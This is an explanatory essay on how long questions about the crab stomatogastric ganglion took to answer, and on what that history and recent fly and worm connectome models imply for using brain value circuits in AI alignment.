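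Both versions predicted the size and timing of the synaptic currents reasonably well but got the shape of one of them wrong. The model had evidently assigned part of the synaptic current to I_int. The equation allows this because the change in voltage depends only on the sum of the two currents. If the true currents at some moment are 2 nanoamperes from the cell itself and 3 from the synapse, a model with 4 and 1 predicts the same change.

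To prevent this, Burghi and colleagues made the model's synapse follow the usual equation for a conductance, g(V − E). They set E to its true value of −80 millivolts and made g increase with the other cell's voltage. The model then reproduced the first synaptic current accurately and the second with a small error. It predicted voltage less accurately, however, scoring about 0.75 compared with 0.80 for the model with the wrong currents.

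Even the improved model combined all the currents in I_int, so it gave no separate conductances for sodium, potassium or calcium channels. It could estimate how the total current responds to small voltage changes at different speeds, which gave a plausible picture of when each cell is excitable. That may be enough to predict what a cell will do next, but it would not be enough to predict the effect of a drug that blocks one type of channel.

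The results come from a single pair of cells, but the method is fast enough to fit a model while the preparation is still alive. An experimenter could therefore use the model to choose the next disturbance and then test its predictions. For a natural synapse, though, the experimenter would have to measure the reversal potential separately and would have no exact record of the current to check the answer against.

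## How long each question took, and what that implies for circuits behind human values

Since 1968, researchers have answered some questions about the ganglion within about ten years, while others have stayed open for more than thirty. In the summer of that year, Hartline and Maynard had silver hook electrodes and no agreed wiring diagram. Burghi and colleagues can now fit a model of two neurons while the neurons are still alive.

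Each count in the table runs from the first experiment or model aimed at the question to the point when later researchers began to build on the answer instead of arguing about it. The start and end dates are judgement calls, and another reader of the same papers could move most of them by a few years.

| Question | First serious attempt | Accepted answer | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pyloric neurons connect, and by what kind of synapse? | 1972 | 1982 | 10 |
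| Which neuron sets the pyloric rhythm? | 1968 | 1982 | 14 |
| How can one wiring diagram produce many rhythms? | early 1980s | about 1991 | about 10 |
| Why do different peptides affect a neuron in similar ways? | 1992 | 2000 | 8 |
| How does the ganglion produce the chewing rhythm? | 1974 | 2013, for two of ten known versions | 39 |
| Do crabs with similar rhythms have different conductances? | 2004 | 2009 | 5 |
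| What do modulators do in the mixtures found in a living crab? | 2000 | open | 26 so far |
| How will a particular crab's circuit respond to a new disturbance? | 2007 | open | 19 so far |
| What keeps the circuit working while its cells replace their channels? | 1993 | open | 33 so far |

Most of the questions answered quickly were about which part matters, or whether something happens at all. Two of the open questions, on mixtures and disturbances, depend on numbers that differ from one crab to the next. In 1980 Selverston doubted that the techniques of the day could fully explain any but the simplest of these circuits. His doubt was therefore too pessimistic about the basic account of the pyloric rhythm, though it has held up fairly well for the complete one.

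Explaining the chewing rhythm took almost three times as long as explaining the pyloric pacemaker. Size can't be the reason, because the two circuits share a ganglion and several neurons. The chewing rhythm rarely runs without modulators from outside the ganglion, and it runs differently depending on which modulators are present. Dependence on outside signals may predict slow progress better than the number of cells does.

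### The argument from the stomach to values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Some alignment researchers hope to learn from value circuits, the brain circuits that produce the drives and motivations from which human values arise. The history of research on the ganglion suggests that this will be slow, but that is an extrapolation from the table, not a finding of the research itself.

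1. Researchers needed about a decade to work out the pyloric circuit's connections and pacemaker. After more than fifty years they still can't predict how a given crab's circuit will respond to a new disturbance.
2. The features that held them up also occur in value circuits. These are modulators, conductances that vary between animals, and different mechanisms with the same output.
3. Value circuits have far more neurons than the ganglion, and experimenters can't take them out of a person and keep them working in a dish.
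4. A circuit that is larger and harder to reach takes at least as long to understand at the same level of detail.
5. Alignment needs value circuits explained at the level of detail that is still missing for the ganglion.
6. Explaining value circuits well enough for alignment will therefore take several decades from a serious start.

Premise 2 is probably right. Neuromodulators affect sleep, stress, mood and pain in mammals, and neurons of the same type vary several-fold even in genetically identical mice.

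The first premise combines two very different durations. Counting only the basic account gives ten years, while counting the open questions gives fifty or more. The time a question has been open is also only a minimum for how long it will take to answer. There has been no accepted account of what keeps the circuit working for thirty-three years, and one could come next year or in 2090.

All of these durations come from one ganglion, and a fairly small group of laboratories did much of the work. More people and money might have shortened them, though perhaps not by much where one answer depended on another. For example, researchers needed to know roughly what the circuit was before they could usefully study how modulators change it.

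### Faster tools for the fastest question

Premise 4, which assumes that today's researchers work at the speed of their predecessors, is plainly false for wiring. Mapping the ganglion by recording from pairs of cells took up to 870 tests. The same method would take about 16 billion tests for the 125,000 neurons of a fly's central brain, or more than 400,000 years at a hundred tests a day. Researchers have instead used electron microscopy and automated image analysis to produce a connectome of that brain, a map of its neurons and the chemical synapses between them.

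But wiring was already one of the quicker questions to answer for the ganglion, and the tools have improved less for the questions that stayed open. *A connectome is not enough* (Scheffer and Meinertzhagen, 2021) lists at least 15 areas that need more work once the fly's connectome is complete. It rates current understanding of neuromodulators and hormones as low, and reports some work on them but "no systematic effort". Electron microscopy also shows electrical synapses poorly and does not reveal which receptors a cell has.

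Modulators are especially laborious to study because they can act in combination. With 200 modulators there are 200 × 199/2 = 19,900 possible pairs, and the effect of a pair may not equal the sum of its separate effects. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen conclude that researchers need a general understanding so that they don't have to study every case separately. The current I_MI is an example of how this can work. Six substances share it in LP, and it limits their combined effect, so researchers don't have to test all fifteen pairs.

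### A worm with ten times as many neurons

The worm *C. elegans* has about ten times as many neurons as the ganglion, so it is a useful check on the role of size. Anatomists mapped its wiring with electron microscopy while knowing very little about what the cells did.

Chalfie and colleagues published the laser experiments on the worm's touch response in 1985, a year before the full map came out. So explaining this behaviour took no longer in the worm's larger nervous system than explaining the ganglion did.

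PVC, the only class of neuron that proved essential for touch on the tail, hardly stands out in the diagram. It receives four of the touch neurons' 31 synapses, while the average across the 11 classes is about 2.8. For touch on the head, the essential link accounts for only 2 of 58 synapses.

By 2013, 27 years after the full wiring diagram appeared, researchers had linked over 60% of the worm's neuron types to at least one behaviour. They still did not know what most of the connections did, or even which of the chemical ones were excitatory. This fits Bargmann and Marder's argument that a wiring diagram establishes only which configurations a circuit could take.

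Another of the worm's circuits is closer to a motivation. The sensory neuron ADL detects a pheromone released by other worms. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while its electrical synapses promote gathering with other worms. A neuropeptide receptor in a neighbouring cell can silence the electrical route. Nobody could tell from the wiring alone whether the worm is attracted or repelled, which is the first thing we would want to know about a circuit behind a value.

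Simulations of the worm are still incomplete. BAAIWorm, a recent one, connects detailed model neurons to a simulated body and surroundings. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), it represents one kind of behaviour and is not a complete digital copy of the worm's nervous system.

### What the fly models predict

The fruit fly *Drosophila* is the strongest case against the argument. Before its full connectome was available, modellers guessed the connections from the shapes and positions of about 15% of its neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes two such attempts, from 2019 and 2022, and says they had limited power to predict the activity of particular cells.

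Two years later, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated 127,400 neurons with the measured connections. Every model neuron follows the same rule. It adds up its inputs, fires when its voltage reaches a threshold and then resets. The model had only one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron's voltage.

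The model predicted which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis, the first step in feeding. Researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 of them would activate the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would have no effect, 4 had one.

That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. But most neurons have no effect on the proboscis, so answering "no effect" every time would have scored 92 out of 106, or 87%. More tellingly, the model found 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, which is impressive for a model with one free parameter and no recordings of activity to fit.

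The model's failures resemble problems already known from work on the ganglion. One neuron type, Phantom, makes the fly extend its proboscis, apparently by inhibiting a cell that inhibits the feeding pathway. The model missed this because its neurons are silent at rest, so Phantom had no activity to suppress. Another type, Usnea, is important for feeding in the animal but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disrupted an enzyme that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the effect was like silencing the cell. Usnea therefore probably works at least partly through neuromodulation, which the model leaves out.

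In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) added a second kind of information, the task the circuit performs. They modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, taking the connections from microscopy. They then used deep learning to adjust 734 unknown properties of cells and synapses until the network could detect motion in video clips.

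They did this 50 times and compared the ten best networks with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Taken together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. They also identified the two groups of cells, T4 and T5, that experimenters already knew were sensitive to the direction of motion. Networks with the right connections but random values for the unknown properties predicted the brightness responses well but direction sensitivity poorly, so predicting direction sensitivity also required fitting those values to the task.

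Even with both, the answer was not unique. For one type of T4 cell, some of the 50 networks preferred upward motion, as the real cell does, while others preferred downward motion or had no preference. The three groups had average task errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so task error barely distinguished them. A recording from that one cell type could show which group was correct. Selecting the networks that matched the real cell's preference also gave the correct responses for two of the cell types that supply its input.

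Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the general form of this problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They trained one artificial network to copy the activity of another that had the same connections but different cell properties. The shared connections were often not enough to determine the activity. According to an abstract for a talk on the work, listed by World Wide, recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity. If that holds in real brains, predicting what a circuit does would not require measuring every conductance in every cell.

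### Which claims survived in 2026

Researchers have since tested how much of this success depends on the wiring, often by shuffling the connections and checking whether the model gets worse. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the synaptic strengths, sugar activated the feeding motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 with the original strengths.

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, objects that such comparisons between real and shuffled wiring don't vary the properties the connectome doesn't record. Modellers often tune those properties until the real wiring works and then give the shuffled version the same values, though it might have worked with different ones.

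One of Liu's test cases was the mushroom body, a centre for learning in the fly. Cells there respond to odours. Dopamine neurons signal reward or punishment and weaken particular synapses, so the fly learns which odours to approach. Liu simulated the mushroom body with 200 combinations of seven unmeasured properties.

- In the real wiring, reward and punishment dopamine reach mostly separate sets of output neurons. Mixing them made learning worse in 88% of the combinations in which the real circuit learned well, and never made it clearly better.
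- The connections from the odour cells to the output neurons beat a shuffled version by 0.09 in accuracy when Liu tuned each version separately. When Liu allowed only properties consistent with other data, the real wiring lost by 0.09.

The second result depended on what share of the active odour cells belonged to one subtype. Imaging suggests the share is about 44%, and at that value the model with the real wiring didn't learn at all. Since flies do learn, Liu attributes the failure to the model and not to the fly's wiring.

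*FlyHack* (2026) raises a similar concern about the motion model. In Liu's summary, conclusions about the model's mechanism depend on which trained network a researcher examines and how they disturb it. Liu also cites work on the fly's compass circuit in which two reconstructions of the wiring could differ as much as the wiring of two individual flies.

Of the circuits in these models, the fly's mushroom body is the closest to a value circuit, since it marks smells as good or bad. A broad claim about the layout of reward and punishment there survived every test, but a narrower claim about which cells connect to which outputs did not. Similarly, the broad account of the ganglion came early, while the details remained unresolved.

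### No period and phase for values

The best support for the argument comes from measurement. Prinz and colleagues could sort twenty million model circuits because they defined success by fifteen numbers from a nerve recording. Only 2.2% passed, and a test that strict is useful only if it rarely misclassifies circuits.

Suppose the test had misjudged 5% of the good circuits and 5% of the bad ones. The good circuits it accepted would have made up 2.1% of the total, and the bad ones 4.9%, so about 70% of the accepted circuits would have been failures. A 5% error rate would be optimistic for human values, because people's choices often conflict with what they say they care about and there is no agreed way to decide which is right.

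As with the ganglion, researchers modeling fly circuits could check the output against something known, such as whether the proboscis extends or the direction of motion in a video clip. Lappalainen and colleagues needed the task to find the properties that the connectome didn't specify. For a value circuit, the task is a large part of what researchers are trying to discover.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred the unknown function of six cell types in the fly from their connections. He predicts that they help the fly see shapes, and leaves others to test this. But he could draw on decades of research into how visual neurons represent edges.

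This difficulty is much smaller for simple drives, because experimenters can weigh the food an animal eats or count how often it mates. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* (2022) traces the fly's feeding pathway from taste neurons to motor neurons, through three or four synapses, and shows how it combines taste with hunger. The pathway is a small but complete example of a circuit in which an internal need changes behavior. Fairness and honesty have no comparable measure, and it isn't obvious that they come from a circuit of their own.

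The two versions of the chewing circuit produced the same rhythm until the hormone CCAP slowed one and sped up the other. Two models of a value circuit could likewise predict the same choices in every situation researchers had tried, but different choices in a new one. An AI system built on the wrong model would then behave well until its circumstances changed. Matching ordinary behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism, though no experiment on value circuits has tested this analogy.

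### How much detail alignment would need

Premise 5 is the weakest. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen say that engineers understand a system when they can predict, without an experiment, what switching a part on or off will do. They add that the level of detail is "somewhat arbitrary". A circuit explanation can leave out the chemistry, just as a chemical explanation can leave out quantum mechanics.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed working out how the brain's innate drives produce human social instincts, in order to give an AI similar ones. He looks for these drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain. This would require knowing the rule that a drive follows, such as which signals trigger it and what it then rewards, but probably not the potassium conductance of each cell. Similarly, a programmer could imitate the pyloric rhythm from the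 1982 account, which describes a pacemaker, two followers and two delays.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, covers several approaches. It recommends that national laboratories, non-profits or start-ups build some of the necessary tools and collect the data. It also says that many of the approaches are still speculative and depend on significant advances in both fields. Because the approaches differ, no single time estimate can apply to all of them. An approach that copied a general principle of learning might not need a value circuit at all, but one that copied a particular person's brain would face the questions that remain open about the ganglion.

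Some evidence from mammals suggests that a coarse description of a circuit's wiring can explain much of its activity. In *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces*, Zhang, Zhang and Mihalas (2025) studied about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex for which both the wiring and the activity are available. Because the neurons' joint activity varies in far fewer ways than their wiring could, they infer that only a small fraction of the information in the connectome appears to matter for that activity. Their inference concerns visual activity in a mouse, and a different part of the wiring could matter for a motive.

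A coarse rule also has to hold outside the conditions in which researchers found it. No one could have predicted from the 1982 account that the pyloric rhythm survives at 23 °C and fails in varied ways above it. For an AI system that will meet situations no human has faced, knowing the conditions under which the rule holds matters as much as knowing the rule. Finding those conditions may require some of the detail that a coarse description leaves out, which is the best remaining defence of premise 5.

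The argument therefore doesn't hold for every use of value circuits. It is fairly convincing for predicting how one person's circuits would respond to new conditions, since researchers can't yet do this for the circuits that control a crab's stomach. The pyloric circuit and the fly's feeding pathway suggest that finding the rule behind a basic drive could plausibly take about a decade of focused work, although the chewing rhythm suggests that heavy dependence on modulators could triple that. The ganglion gives hardly any guide to timing for values in the ordinary sense, because the researchers studying it always had a way to recognise the right answer.

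AI may also shorten the work. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a simulation study of the fly, acknowledges using Anthropic's model Claude for part of its code and figures. Writing code faster would help with simulations more than with dissections, and many questions about the ganglion took a long time to answer because they required experiments.

Whether a decade is soon enough depends on how quickly AI advances, and forecasts differ widely. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave roughly 60% odds that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century. A ten-year study of one drive, started now, would finish in 2036, eight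 years after the first date and fourteen before the second.
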